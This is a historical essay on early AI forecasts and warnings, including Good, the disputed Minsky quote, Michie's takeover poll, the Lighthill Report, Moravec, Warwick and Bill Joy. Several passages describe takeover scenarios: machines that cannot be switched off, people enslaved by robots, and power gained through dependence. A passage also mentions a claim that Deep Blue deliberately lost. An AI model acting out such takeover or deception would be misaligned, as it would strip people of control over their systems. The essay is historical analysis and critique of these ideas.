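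Good didn't derive the factor of two, but in a 1962 essay, which Muehlhauser quotes, he had given a reason to expect something like it. Evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, and creatures in human form have existed for only about a million of those years. Good argued that the hard part is therefore building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A baby would cost many times more than the lizard, but a "baby Newton" would cost only a small percentage more than an ordinary baby. The time evolution took is a loose guide to what engineers will find difficult, but the comparison gives some reason to doubt that machines would stop improving at the level of a clever person.

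The condition about docility is strange because people are to stay in control by following instructions from the machine they want to control, so they have to trust it before they can check it. Good didn't explain how to make a machine docile. Gizmodo noted that people who quote the passage nearly always leave out the condition, along with the paper's opening sentence about human survival. Without the condition, the passage reads like a promise of permanent leisure.

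Good took the promise seriously. He cited an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100 billion to the world, and suggested valuing an ultraintelligent machine at a "megakeynes", or a million times as much. He added that "the sign is uncertain", because the human race might become redundant. He doubted that anybody would put up more than a thousandth of a Keynes, about £100 million, and thought even this might be hard to raise without building the machine first.

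### Good's dates

| Published | What Good expected | His estimate | Years implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A really useful artificial brain | 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1.5 | 1972–1989 |
| 1962 | Machines tackle the hardest problems of science | 1978 | 1978 |
| 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine | more probable than not in the twentieth century | by 2000 |
| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | about 1994, plus or minus ten years | 1984–2004 |

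Good's 1959 guess about when an artificial brain would be built applied only if it was "done during the next 100 years", which he thought more likely than not. He therefore allowed a real chance that nobody would build one before 2059. If somebody does build one by then, his range was too early, and if nobody does, the range doesn't apply.

Good's estimate of 20 years rested on rough reasoning. The enormous number of neurons in the human cortex counted against a quick success. But he expected that within ten years electronic parts might work a million times as fast as neurons, and that engineers could select designs intelligently, where evolution had been wasteful and blind. He also thought that a mechanical brain would be of little use until it was close to a critical size, so the world might go very quickly from having no good machines to having a great many. He therefore favoured work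 on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers, which would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

Good's guess of 1978 is compatible with his statement in the 1965 paper that the machine would more probably than not arrive by 2000. He finished the first draft of that paper in April 1963, soon after publishing the guess, so the later date in the table does not show that he had changed his mind. By 1970 he had moved his central date to 1994, sixteen years later than the one he had given eight years before.

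In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) proposed starting an association to deal with the dangers of an ultraintelligent machine. This was his most practical warning, and it came with his latest predicted date for such a machine, which he still expected within a few decades.

Good was right about a fair amount of the engineering. He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would probably use a very large artificial neural network, learn partly from positive and negative reinforcement, and handle ordinary language very well. Today's leading AI systems fit that description, although they don't use the tiny radio transmitters he proposed for connecting the artificial neurons. His forecast of 2000 was wrong, but it is more fairly called premature than foolish.

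### What *Life* printed

Good's deadlines never became famous. People instead quote one attributed to Marvin Minsky of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the 20 November 1970 issue of *Life* magazine. In an article about a robot built at Stanford, the journalist Brad Darrach reported that Minsky had told him "with quiet certitude" that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being would exist in three to eight years. It would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. It would then educate itself, reach genius level in a few months, and a few months later have powers that were "incalculable". Darrach wrote that other researchers found this timetable a bit wishful and asked for fifteen years.

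Muehlhauser checked histories of AI to see whether Minsky said it, and the evidence against the quotation is strong. Minsky denied it at once. The historian Pamela McCorduck reported that he was angry enough to write a long rebuttal, and in an interview published in 1997 he called the quotation "made up". Bert Raphael, a researcher who spent a lot of time with Darrach for the article, said that many of its direct quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. He also said that Darrach described seeing the robot hurry from office to office, although the team was changing computers during his visit and never showed him anything.

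These people had an obvious motive to disown an embarrassing article, but anybody can check some of Darrach's other mistakes. He misspelled the name of Stanford's robot, Shakey, as "Shaky" throughout, and he called Alan Turing "Ronald". He claimed that with the right equipment the robot could travel about the moon for months without direction from Earth and lay planks over crevices. The historian Daniel Crevier noted that it could barely travel down a straight corridor.

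Minsky was an optimist all the same. In 1961, when he was 33, he said that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". In 1967 he wrote that the problem of artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. Someone with these views might have made a rash prediction to a reporter. But he would have had to become far more optimistic in only three years to go from "within a generation" to three to eight years. Minsky later said that around 1970 he had agreed with his colleague John McCarthy that an intelligent system would take from four to four hundred years. That may be hindsight, because Muehlhauser found no record of Minsky endorsing this estimate before 1981.

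The quotation is too doubtful to count against Minsky, and it isn't needed, because a prediction he did make, in 1967, also failed. But even if the quotation was made up, it could have hurt the field's reputation if *Life*'s many readers believed it.

### What other scientists expected

Herbert Simon's line about "any work that a man can do" is genuine. In context, he was applying comparative advantage, the idea that it is most productive to give each worker the tasks at which they are least outclassed. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still does better to hire the secretary and spend the time on law. Simon argued that people would likewise keep some jobs even if machines could technically do all of them. He expected people to spend somewhat less time on the daily work of an organisation and somewhat more on maintaining the system that did it.

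Muehlhauser takes this passage as a reason to doubt that Simon meant human-level AI at all, which seems too generous. Comparative advantage works even when one party is better at everything, so the context removes the threat of mass unemployment but doesn't weaken the claim about what machines would be able to do. That claim proved wrong, because machines still could not do all the work a man can do by 1980.

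Many eminent scientists were unpersuaded at the time. At a panel discussion in 1961, McCarthy and Minsky tried to make John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, more optimistic. Minsky offered to bet that an IBM computer of the day could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. "How long do we have to wait?" Pierce asked. "Will I live so long?" He complained of a "wonderful tendency" to talk about future things that nobody can prove will not happen. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, wrote in 1963 that, judging by the machines then in existence, machine takeover was a bridge a long way off, "if we ever have to cross it at all".

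There is also a survey, which is better evidence of what experts thought than any list of quotations. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, reported a poll taken the year before of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence. About 27% of those who answered expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% expected them in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that. (The figures add up to 101 because of rounding.)

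The median answer was 50 years, or 2022. AI Impacts, a research group that collects AI forecasts, pointed out in *Michie and overoptimism* that this is not much more optimistic than the answers experts gave four decades later. The poll seems to have offered only five answers, so people who meant 35 years may have rounded up. Even so, its 63 answers greatly outnumber the eleven other forecasts from before 1980 in a standard collection, though the predictions people remember from this period came from its optimists.

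Respondents to the poll also rated the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half called the risk negligible, most of the rest called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming. Nearly half of these specialists therefore thought machine takeover was a serious possibility, fifty years before the recent wave of public warnings.

This result deserves some caution because Michie gave no exact numbers for the question and didn't define "takeover". AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* also notes that it isn't clear whether he ran the poll himself. Most respondents also thought that success in machine intelligence would enrich human culture. Only about a quarter expected human-level machines within 20 years, so some of those who saw a substantial risk must have expected it to be decades away, unless many people skipped the question.

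Michie's own concern was more practical. In June 1972, a working party convened by the Rockefeller Foundation had discussed computer networks that might one day run a city's telephones, electricity, traffic, police and banks. The members saw a danger that city dwellers would come to depend on systems that nobody could fully understand or control anymore. They gave no date for this, and their warning sounds quite modern. They suggested remedies including auditing procedures for computer programs, and programs to help people understand other programs.

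### What Lighthill criticised

Michie's article appeared in February 1973, as his field was getting into serious trouble. Britain's Science Research Council, which paid for much of the country's university research, had been receiving more and more applications for AI projects. The main groups were at Edinburgh, where Michie worked, and at Sussex. Edinburgh also wanted an expensive American computer of the kind most US researchers used.

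The council's chairman, Brian Flowers, asked James Lighthill for an outside opinion. Lighthill held the chair of applied mathematics at Cambridge and was an expert on fluid flow. He described himself as a lay person who had spent two months reading about AI and talking to people in the field. His survey, dated July 1972, came out early the next year with comments by four other scientists, in a volume now known as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

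Lighthill divided AI into three kinds of work:

- **A, advanced automation:** replacing people with machines for specific purposes, such as reading characters, translating languages, assembling products or proving theorems.
- **B, the bridge, or building robots:** making devices that mimic human abilities without doing any useful job, in the hope that this helps both A and C.
- **C, computer-based research on the central nervous system:** using computer models to test theories in biology and psychology.

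He did not object to the aims of automation or brain research. He thought both had made "rather respectable progress" in 25 years, although people's expectations had been "frequently disappointed", and machine translation and speech recognition had gone particularly badly. He mainly objected to the bridge between the two fields, where he thought progress had been even more disappointing and researchers had failed to give good reasons for doing the work at all. This criticism threatened the whole field, because without the bridge artificial intelligence was not a single subject, only some engineering and some biology that shared a few terms.

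One of Lighthill's technical complaints was about the combinatorial explosion. A program that has to choose among ten options at each of ten steps faces ten billion possible paths, and an eleventh step makes it a hundred billion. A computer ten times as fast can therefore search only one step further in the same time. Lighthill wrote that in theorem proving this had rapidly cancelled out the benefit of more powerful computers. Michie agreed that the problem was real and called it "the natural enemy" of the AI researcher, but he argued that programs could limit the search by using stored knowledge to rule out most paths beforehand.

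Lighthill also asked why robots were so popular with researchers. He mentioned the public's long fascination with artificial beings, from the medieval homunculus through *Frankenstein* to modern science fiction, and asked how far scientists were obliged to cater to it. This resembles the later habit of dismissing AI risk as a film plot, except that Lighthill was mocking people who built robots rather than people who feared them.

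McCarthy replied that if one took the three categories seriously, most AI researchers would "lose intellectual contact with Lighthill immediately". He had a point, because most people in the field wanted to understand intelligence, whether in a brain or a computer, and Lighthill's scheme had no category for that aim. If the bridge category exists only to serve automation and biology, work that serves neither will look like a failure. But a funding council is entitled to ask for results, and some of Lighthill's critics could offer mostly hopes.

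The overview with the online copy of the *Lighthill Report* describes the outcome as a "massive loss of confidence" in AI among British academics and their funders, which lasted for almost a decade. According to one history that Muehlhauser quotes, the government used the report as the basis for ending support at all but two universities. AI research continued in Britain, but the next major programme began only after a review meeting in September 1982.

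### Did failed predictions bring the cut?

The standard account is partly right, because Lighthill did fault AI for disappointing expectations, but these were expectations about research results. He described programs that couldn't translate, recognise speech or prove hard theorems. He was not reacting to an alarm either, since he complained that automation had come too slowly, which is nearly the opposite of what Wiener had told the car workers' union.

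Most of the famous deadlines fell too late to explain Lighthill's report. When he finished it in July 1972, Good's 1978 deadline was six years away, and Simon's deadline for machines that could do "any work" was eight. Even the doubtful forecast in *Life* had until at least 1973. No dated warning about losing control of machines had yet failed, though the dates of two other well-known predictions had passed. Simon and Newell had predicted a computer chess champion by the late 1960s, which was a boast about progress, and Wiener had predicted mass unemployment, which had no bearing on whether robots were worth funding.

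Lighthill might well have written much the same report even if the forecasters had said nothing. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, examined Lighthill's and Michie's papers and found that Lighthill had believed throughout his career that the best research stays close to practical problems. In the early 1950s he held back a paper on aerodynamic noise for sixteen months to rewrite it for engine designers. In the 1960s he told other mathematicians that a successful school of applied mathematics needs contact with places where people use its work. A laboratory robot that stacked rings on pegs was bound to do badly by this standard.

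Agar also shows that the report was less independent than it looked, because the Science Research Council, which was paying for it, gave Lighthill early guidance about its direction. The report is therefore weaker evidence of how AI's record looked to a fair-minded outsider.

Local quarrels probably mattered as well. The sociologist James Fleck wrote that Edinburgh's AI group aroused hostility in other departments because it had so much talent and publicity and did so little teaching. In a 1982 letter, Lighthill defended his report by saying that it had "greatly helped" AI at Edinburgh, where the work could go on while Michie "moved to the sidelines". Lighthill was hardly a neutral judge of his own report, but the letter suggests that he had Michie in mind as well as the field. Agar thinks that Lighthill's three categories are so similar to a diagram Michie drew for the council in the mid-1960s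 that they must derive from it. The diagram showed automation at one end of the field, brain research at the other and a bridge between them marked with a question mark.

Events in the United States also count against the simple story that bold forecasts brought on funding cuts. Minsky, Simon and McCarthy all worked there, so if the story were true, American researchers should have suffered most. Some did lose money. The government cancelled its funding of machine translation after an expert committee reported in 1966 that no general translation of scientific texts was in prospect. Research on neural networks dwindled after Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in a 1969 book that simple networks had severe limits. The Mansfield Amendment also made the Pentagon's research agency favour projects with a military purpose, which hurt basic AI research regardless of what anyone had forecast.

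The historian Nils Nilsson calls the years from about 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes" for American AI, because the promise of applications kept overall funding up. A student who visited MIT's laboratory in 1974 remembered "explosive growth". Many histories label these years the first AI winter, a period of reduced funding and interest, but the label fits Britain much better than America.

### What researchers learned

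AI researchers themselves blamed their old promises. Patrick Winston of MIT told *Fortune* in 1982 that when money was hard to get, the field had found itself "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration", and he worried that a new fad would end in the same disappointment. Two years later, when business was booming, senior scientists at a panel discussion reminded colleagues of earlier failures, and Drew McDermott warned of a coming "AI Winter". The phrase began as an insiders' warning against hype. McDermott wanted researchers to discipline themselves and educate the public.

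Researchers seeking grants had reason to stop talking about machines as clever as people. By the later 1970s McCarthy was telling reporters that such machines might be five to 500 years away, and that the field needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins coming first. Companies bought expert systems, which copied a specialist's decisions in one narrow area, and researchers could sell these without mentioning general intelligence.

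This caution may also have discouraged warnings. Warning that machines could one day take control meant claiming that they could one day be extremely capable, and that kind of claim had become embarrassing. A scientist who privately shared the worry of those who called takeover a substantial risk in 1972 would have had good professional reasons to keep quiet. If that happened, the broken promises of the 1960s did damage the later reception of AI risk, but by keeping experts silent rather than by making the public skeptical.

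The evidence for this is indirect. Many researchers had learned that the problem was harder than they thought, and people who now expected human-level machines to be a century away had less reason to bring up the danger. Most early AI papers had not included predicted dates anyway, so there was little talk to suppress. The poll also has no follow-up from around 1980 to show whether the experts had changed their minds or only stopped voicing their views.

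Published forecasts did become rare, though. The collection that Muehlhauser examined has only three by individuals between 1971 and 1992, two of them by the roboticist Hans Moravec. Its compilers may have missed some.

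## Roboticists who foretold machine rule: Moravec, Warwick and de Garis

By the 1980s most AI researchers had stopped giving dates for human-level machines, but Hans Moravec, who ran the Mobile Robot Laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University, kept giving them. Kevin Warwick, professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, and Hugo de Garis, who designed hardware for artificial brains, later wrote books for general readers. All three expected machines to succeed people or rule them, but Moravec mostly looked forward to it, while Warwick and de Garis warned about it.

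### How Moravec calculated his dates

As a student at Stanford in the 1970s, Moravec worked on a mobile robot that could see. Finding a few patterns in one picture took the laboratory's computer minutes, and matching the views from two eyes took hours. A person does far more every tenth of a second. John McCarthy, who had founded the laboratory, thought existing computers lacked only the right programs, but Moravec decided they were about a million times too slow.

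In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), published in the science fiction magazine *Analog*, Moravec argued that engineers could close this gap in ten years and that machines might equal people "perhaps by the next decade". He later called the plan implausible because it would have required spending billions of dollars on what might be a single humanlike machine.

By 1999 he had a more careful method, which Moravec, in *Rise of the Robots*, explained step by step. The retina at the back of the eye contains a thin layer of nerve tissue that detects edges and movement, and scientists understand it fairly well. It covers about a million small regions of the image and makes about ten detections a second in each. Moravec knew from his own programs that one such detection takes a computer at least 100 instructions, so the retina's work is worth:

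1,000,000 regions × 10 detections × 100 instructions = 1 billion instructions a second

The whole brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as this layer, which gives 75 trillion instructions a second. Moravec rounded this up to 100 trillion.

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec had scaled up by the number of neurons instead, and got only 10 trillion. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) said he switched because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. The tenfold difference matters little, because if computers double in power for their price every one or two years, a tenfold increase takes only three to seven years.

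The last step was to extend the price trend. In 1999 a typical personal computer needed to be about a million times more powerful, which is twenty doublings. Power for a given price had doubled every two years before the 1980s, every 18 months during them, and every year in the 1990s. Twenty doublings would therefore take twenty years at the fastest rate and forty at the slowest. Moravec allowed thirty or forty, and expected a freely moving machine with human intellectual abilities by 2040. (The line printed above his article says 2050.)

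Moravec (1998) also had to explain why AI had not improved much while computers were getting so much cheaper. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, he blamed budgets. Researchers had used $10 million machines in the 1960s but $10,000 workstations by the late 1980s. Because their budgets had shrunk as fast as computing prices, their programs had been stuck for thirty years with roughly the computing power of an insect. He argued that once the machines could get no cheaper, their power would rise and AI would become more capable.

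### What held and what failed

| Written | What Moravec expected | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | Human equivalence, given a crash programme | 1988 | nobody paid for the programme |
| 1988 | Ten trillion operations a second for $10 million | before 2010 | met by 2004 |
| 1988 | A general-purpose robot for the home | 1998 | missed |
| 1988 | Humanlike performance in a $10,000 computer | 2028 | open |
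| 1998 | Small vacuum robots for the home | 2005 | met |
| 1998 | Multipurpose "universal robots" | 2010 | missed |
| 1998 | Humanlike performance in a $1,000 computer | 2038 | open |

Moravec's hardware prediction held up well. In 2004, Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about six million dollars and measured their combined speed at over ten trillion operations a second, several years earlier and at a lower cost than he had predicted.

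Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, admitted that the household robot had not arrived and that the early commercial machines had attracted no customers. "But, this time for sure!" he added, and gave three new dates. By 2010, he expected human-sized robots with minds like a lizard's that could dust, deliver packages and take out the garbage.

By Moravec's own figures, computing power was not what held these robots back. He thought a lizardlike mind would need 5 billion instructions a second. Each of the Virginia Tech computers could perform about 9 billion operations a second (a rough comparison, since benchmarks count operations differently). An ordinary desktop machine therefore had enough power six years before his deadline, but the robots still didn't appear. He had also expected machines to acquire first a lizard's sense of space, then a mouse's adaptability, a monkey's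 imagination and finally human reasoning, but computers could hold a fluent conversation before they could tidy a room.

Moravec's main forecast is still open. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions marks him as wrong because it quotes him in 1988 as confident that computers would have humanlike abilities by around 2010. But *Mind Children* gave that date for a $10 million supercomputer with enough raw power, and one of its sections is headed "Human equivalence in 40 years" (2028). The book's first sentence, quoted by Kirkus Reviews (1988), says robots with human intelligence will be common within fifty years (by 2038). His row in the opening table of cases, which follows the Archive, should therefore read "open", leaving six misses among the fifteen remarks.

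The Archive's reading has some basis, though. If power is what matters, a laboratory with that supercomputer should have had a good chance of building a humanlike machine as soon as it switched the computer on. Moravec answered that robotics researchers couldn't get such computers, so he tied his date to cheap ones. The economist Robin Hanson challenged this in an exchange published as Moravec and Hanson (1998). If progress depends on the computer an average researcher has, he asked, couldn't the field speed up greatly by firing most researchers and giving supercomputers to the rest? It was a good question, because AI companies later did concentrate enormous computing power in a few places, and they built machines that could hold a good conversation before any $1,000 computer was due to match a brain.

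Moravec's evidence from chess was weaker. By his measure, the computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 had about a thirtieth of the power of a human brain. He suggested that Kasparov's brain might be only one-thirtieth efficient at chess, and concluded that the result supported his estimate. But nobody had measured that efficiency, so he could have explained almost any other result the same way.

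In an early review, Kirkus Reviews enjoyed the "sci-fi fun and games" of *Mind Children*, called Moravec highly knowledgeable, and assured readers that the robots wouldn't take over because he preferred symbiosis. This was too reassuring. Moravec did expect a partnership, but he also wrote that in the long run it would matter little whether people were part of the new intelligences. Bill Joy later treated the same ideas as a reason for fear.

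One customer review, reprinted in an online bibliography's entry for *Mind children*, criticizes Moravec for a failed prediction. Nearly twenty years after the book's publication, the reviewer noted that the computing power had arrived but the home robot had not. The reviewer still recommended the later chapters, on a world in which machine intelligence vastly exceeds ours.

### The warnings of Warwick and de Garis

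Warwick's early public warnings were fairly cautious. In *Machines 'could take over planet'*, an article for *The Independent*, Connor (1995) reported Warwick's talk to the British Association, a body that promotes science. Warwick expected a computer to match some human thinking abilities within fifty years. He said machines could begin to take over by the end of the 21st century, and that "it would be crazy to say it can't happen."

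Warwick was far less restrained in March 1997, when his book *March of the Machines* came out. In *Come in humans, your time is up*, Warwick (1997) summarised the argument for *The Times Higher Education Supplement*. He argued that people dominate the earth because they are more intelligent than other animals, not because they are stronger or faster. He predicted that machines will become more intelligent than people, whether or not they are ever conscious, and that people will then face "a life of slavery, with human farms".

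Warwick's best point was his reply to the objection that people could switch a dangerous machine off. Wiener had warned that an off switch is useless to someone who doesn't know when to press it. Warwick argued that people might know when to press it and still be unable to accept the consequences. If a country lets an intelligent system run its missile defences, switching it off leaves the country exposed, and the system may decide to fire before the enemy's system does. He thought the internet was already too big, and people too dependent on it, for anyone to turn it off.

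The article dates machine rule only to "the not too distant future". The book's back cover, reproduced in Vice's *We Must End Our Obsession with Robots That Look Like Humans*, was more specific. It said that robots already had the brain power of insects, would have that of cats within five years and would be more intelligent than humans "in 10 to 50 years". The prediction about cats was due by 2002 and failed on any ordinary understanding of what a cat can do. The prediction about humans remains open until 2047. The publisher's description, as it appears in Schweitzer's *March of the Machines*, a bookseller's listing, mentions only the early end of that range and says robots "could be as intelligent as humans" in ten years. It also says that Warwick wanted a treaty to stop such machines from proliferating.

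In *The Artilect War* (2005), de Garis predicted a catastrophe later still, a war late this century over whether to build "artilects" (artificial intellects), machines vastly more intelligent than any person. "Cosmists" would see building them as a duty, "Terrans" would fear that artilects might wipe people out, and the two sides would fight with weapons that could kill billions. In this scenario people do the killing, possibly before any artilect exists. The forecast can't be proved wrong for decades, and even a peaceful century wouldn't show that artilects would have been safe, because the forecast is of a war between people.

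### Objections to Warwick

Warwick attracted a lot of publicity. In 1998 he had a doctor put a microchip under the skin of his arm and called himself a cyborg. Salon (1999) described him as the futurist most likely to be quoted in the British news. According to a profile in Times Higher Education, some scientists called him a "buffoon" when the Royal Institution, a London charity for science education, chose him to give its Christmas Lectures for young people in 2000.

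*Cyborg off his Christmas tree* (Colton, 2000) made the fullest complaint, on behalf of the committee of Britain's largest and oldest AI society. The committee called Warwick a "masterful self-publicist" whose views were far from those of most AI researchers, and said a badge on his shirt would have done the same job as the chip. It noted that he had often claimed that children of the time would be slaves of robots by the time they were in their fifties, which puts machine rule at around 2050. The committee didn't accuse him of getting a date wrong, and could hardly have done so, because even the cat was not due for another two years.

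The committee was just as annoyed with the physicist Roger Penrose, who held that computers would never be intelligent, and it compared both men to astrologers. It said it tried to discourage people like Warwick in this way: "we refrain from making predictions about the long-term future of AI." This is much more direct evidence of experts keeping quiet than anything from the 1970s. But if specialists won't discuss the long term, the public will hear about it mainly from people like Warwick. The committee did say that debating the technological future was important and that it had no wish to silence Warwick.

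Times Higher Education's *Cyber don shrugs off attack on credibility* (2000) reported that the Royal Institution had received 28 complaints, some of which looked remarkably alike. The institution's director of operations said that part of the robotics world "has it in for Kevin". Warwick replied that the lectures were about exciting children. One parent who attended them all wrote to Times Higher Education that they were balanced and thought-provoking.

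Journalists mostly mocked Warwick's showmanship. The Register's *Captain Cyborg's media monkey business back* (2001) complained that BBC News Online had broken a promise to stop using him as a "walking-talking quote machine". It quoted, with despair, his remark that in twenty years robots could be debating whether to let humans into their house. *I, Cyborg, by Kevin Warwick*, The Independent's review of his next book, called his work a sideshow to real science. Even people who liked the idea of merging with machines worried. In *Robotics and Bad Press*, Russell (2000) told a mailing list of transhumanists, who want to use technology to enhance human beings, that Warwick's stunts threatened their cause.

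Reviewers who took the book seriously objected to its argument. Andrew's *In the Mind of the Machine* (1999), a review of a revised edition in the journal *Kybernetes*, pointed out that Warwick mostly treated intelligence as the power to dominate. That makes it true only by definition that more intelligent machines will dominate. Andrew also thought Warwick was wrong to compare machines with a lone human brain, because a rebellious group of machines would face people working together with loyal machines, which makes a takeover less likely. In the *New Statesman*, John Durant picked out a passage suggesting that the chess computer Deep Blue had deliberately let Kasparov win their 1996 match. Durant wondered how seriously Warwick meant it, and why he kept building robots if he believed his own thesis.

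Andrew still thought the warning deserved careful attention. He judged that Warwick was "jumping the gun" on a deliberate takeover, but thought machines could cause disasters in more ordinary ways, for instance if people came to depend on a reliable system and then ran into an unforeseen bug. So Warwick's critics objected mainly to his showmanship and reasoning, and did so before any of the dates he had predicted had passed.

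### Who remembered them later

There is little direct evidence that people who later judged AI risk had these three in mind, and none of the clearest examples comes from a government official. In the February 2014 *Vice* article, the journalist Martin Robbins quoted the back cover of Warwick's book and said that such extravagant claims had been damaging the reputation of robots for decades. That supports the idea that bold forecasts lost the field some credibility. But Robbins was writing about what robots can do, not about whether AI is dangerous, and he didn't mention that the deadline for the cat had passed. He objected to the belief that computers will become intelligent simply by getting faster, which he compared to expecting a small car to turn into a starship if its owner keeps doubling the horsepower.

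J. Mark Bishop, a computer scientist, had worked with Warwick at Reading. In *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI*, he answered Stephen Hawking's warning of December 2014 by recalling that Warwick had said much the same in 1997. Bishop mentioned AI's long history of overclaiming but relied mainly on philosophical arguments that computers can never be conscious, understand anything or have mathematical insight. He wrote that he had not endorsed Warwick's concerns in 1997 either, so a missed deadline cannot have caused his disbelief.

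These arguments also leave much of Warwick's case unanswered, because he had accepted that machines might never be conscious. Bishop himself feared military robots, which he thought were too stupid to trust with weapons and liable to escalate a conflict faster than people could stop them. Warwick described a very similar danger in the missile system that fires first, but he blamed the machine's intelligence.

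The best-known use of Moravec's supposedly wrong forecast came from Yudkowsky (2021), who was himself deeply worried about AI. He opened *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* with an imaginary Moravec who forecasts human-level AI for about 2010, and used him to attack the practice of deriving dates from the brain. He was criticizing a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, which put the chance of "transformative AI" at 10% by 2031 and 50% by 2052. *Biological Anchors*, a blog post about the dispute, notes that Yudkowsky expected AI sooner than the report did.

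## Bill Joy's essay of 2000 and the US nanotechnology law of 2003

Hans Moravec's forecasts alarmed Bill Joy, a cofounder and the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, a large American computer company. Joy had written much of Berkeley Unix, a widely used operating system, and had helped design several microprocessors, so nobody could easily dismiss him as an enemy of computers. In April 2000 the magazine *Wired* published his essay *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), which argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (engineering with individual atoms and molecules) could make humanity extinct, and that researchers should give up the most dangerous work.

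### Why Joy was afraid

Joy dated his fear to the autumn of 1998, when he met the inventor Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar. Kurzweil was telling the philosopher John Searle that people would become robots or merge with them. Joy had always considered this science fiction, but he respected Kurzweil's record as an inventor and read part of his forthcoming book.

The passage in it that disturbed Joy most turned out to be by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and gravely injured a friend of Joy's. Kaczynski argued that people would let machines make more and more decisions because the machines made better ones, until nobody could run the system without them and "turning them off would amount to suicide". Machines could gain power this way without seizing it or being handed it. Joy called Kaczynski's actions criminally insane but saw some merit in the reasoning,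 which is close to Warwick's argument about the off switch and doesn't require a machine that wants anything.

Joy's own main argument was that a bomb explodes only once, while a machine or germ that can copy itself may become many. If a device makes one copy an hour, and every copy does the same, there are over a thousand after ten hours and over a trillion after forty. The engineer Eric Drexler had warned in the 1980s that tiny replicating machines might outcompete living things and consume the biosphere, a scenario known as "grey goo". Joy added that nuclear weapons require rare materials, secret information and large facilities, whereas the new technologies might require only knowledge, so a small group or even one person could cause a catastrophe.

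This argument fits some of Joy's cases better than others. An engineered germ can copy itself because living cells already do. For nanotechnology, somebody first has to build an "assembler", a molecular machine that can make other things, including more assemblers. To copy itself, an intelligent robot would need mines and factories, or a supply of assemblers. Joy wrote that it was "only a small step" from one intelligent robot to a robot species, but he didn't explain the step. For robots he relied more on Moravec's claim that species rarely survive an encounter with superior competitors, and that claim doesn't depend on runaway copying.

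Joy gave dates for the technologies but not for a catastrophe. He expected molecular electronics, which uses single molecules as circuit parts, to become "enormously lucrative within this decade". He thought the breakthrough to assemblers "quite likely within the next 20 years", and intelligent robots possible by 2030. He estimated that computers would by then be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which means their power would double about every eighteen months.

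Until 1999 physicists had persuaded Joy that nanotechnology wouldn't work any time soon, and he expected progress in computer chips to run into physical limits around 2010. Then a physicist he trusted told him that molecular electronics had become practical. His alarm therefore depended heavily on one recent change in technical opinion. Like Moravec's, his argument also moved quickly from computing power to intelligence, although he admitted that the ability to think was "so clearly absent" from the machines he had designed himself.

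Joy proposed what he called relinquishment, which meant "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge", after considering two alternatives. People could leave Earth, but most would have to stay behind. They could also build defences, such as Drexler's proposed immune system of protective nanomachines, but Joy feared that it might attack the biosphere, as a diseased immune system attacks the body. His precedent for relinquishment was the American decision to abandon biological weapons. Such weapons take enormous effort to invent, but others can then copy them easily, so a country that invents them mostly arms its enemies.

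The precedent is weaker than it looks, because biological weapons have no civilian market. Joy knew this, and wrote that inspectors would have to check commercial laboratories on an unprecedented scale and that companies would resist to protect their secrets. He wanted scientists to adopt something like the Hippocratic oath and to report colleagues who broke it, but he never specified which experiments should stop.

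### The case against giving up research

John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at Berkeley, thought Joy was right to raise the question. But in *Don't Count Society Out* (2001), they accused him of tunnel vision. They thought he had projected each technology into the future and left out the people who would fund, regulate or oppose it.

Their favourite example was the physicist R. M. Langer, who in 1940 predicted uranium-powered homes and cars and considered the remaining problems "difficulties of detail". As late as 1974, experts expected the United States to have some 4,000 nuclear power plants by the end of the century. The country ended up with about 100 because of cost, politics and protest.

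They also pointed to genetically modified food. In the late 1990s its supporters and opponents thought it was unstoppable, but within a few years protesters, regulators and shoppers had greatly slowed it. One company earned less than $1 million from licensing StarLink, a modified maize, and then faced costs of hundreds of millions of dollars when the maize turned up in other people's crops.

Brown and Duguid also cited AI's record against Joy. They wrote that the world was "still waiting" for natural language processing and strong AI, which were always supposedly about to arrive. This is a clear case of sceptics answering an alarm by citing AI's unfulfilled promises, but it takes up only one sentence, and their argument does not depend on it.

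Brown and Duguid's argument works well against the idea that nobody can steer technology, but less well against the particular danger Joy described. StarLink had already spread through the grain supply when the public reacted, though farmers could at least uproot a crop. If something that copies itself quickly is released, protest may come too late. Brown and Duguid also expected a replicator's surroundings to limit its growth, since it needs materials and energy. They would, but in the grey goo scenario the replicator uses the living world as its material, so the limit would offer little protection.

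Kurzweil disagreed with Joy about the remedy more than about the danger. He said he often defended Joy when other people called the scenarios impossible. He set out his case against relinquishment in written testimony to Congress, printed in the House Committee on Science's *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003). He argued that nanotechnology is the eventual result of hundreds of separate efforts to make things smaller, rather than a single field that anyone can close down, and that only a totalitarian state could stop them all. He said a broad ban would push the work underground, leave the expertise with the least responsible people, and prevent researchers from developing cures and defences.

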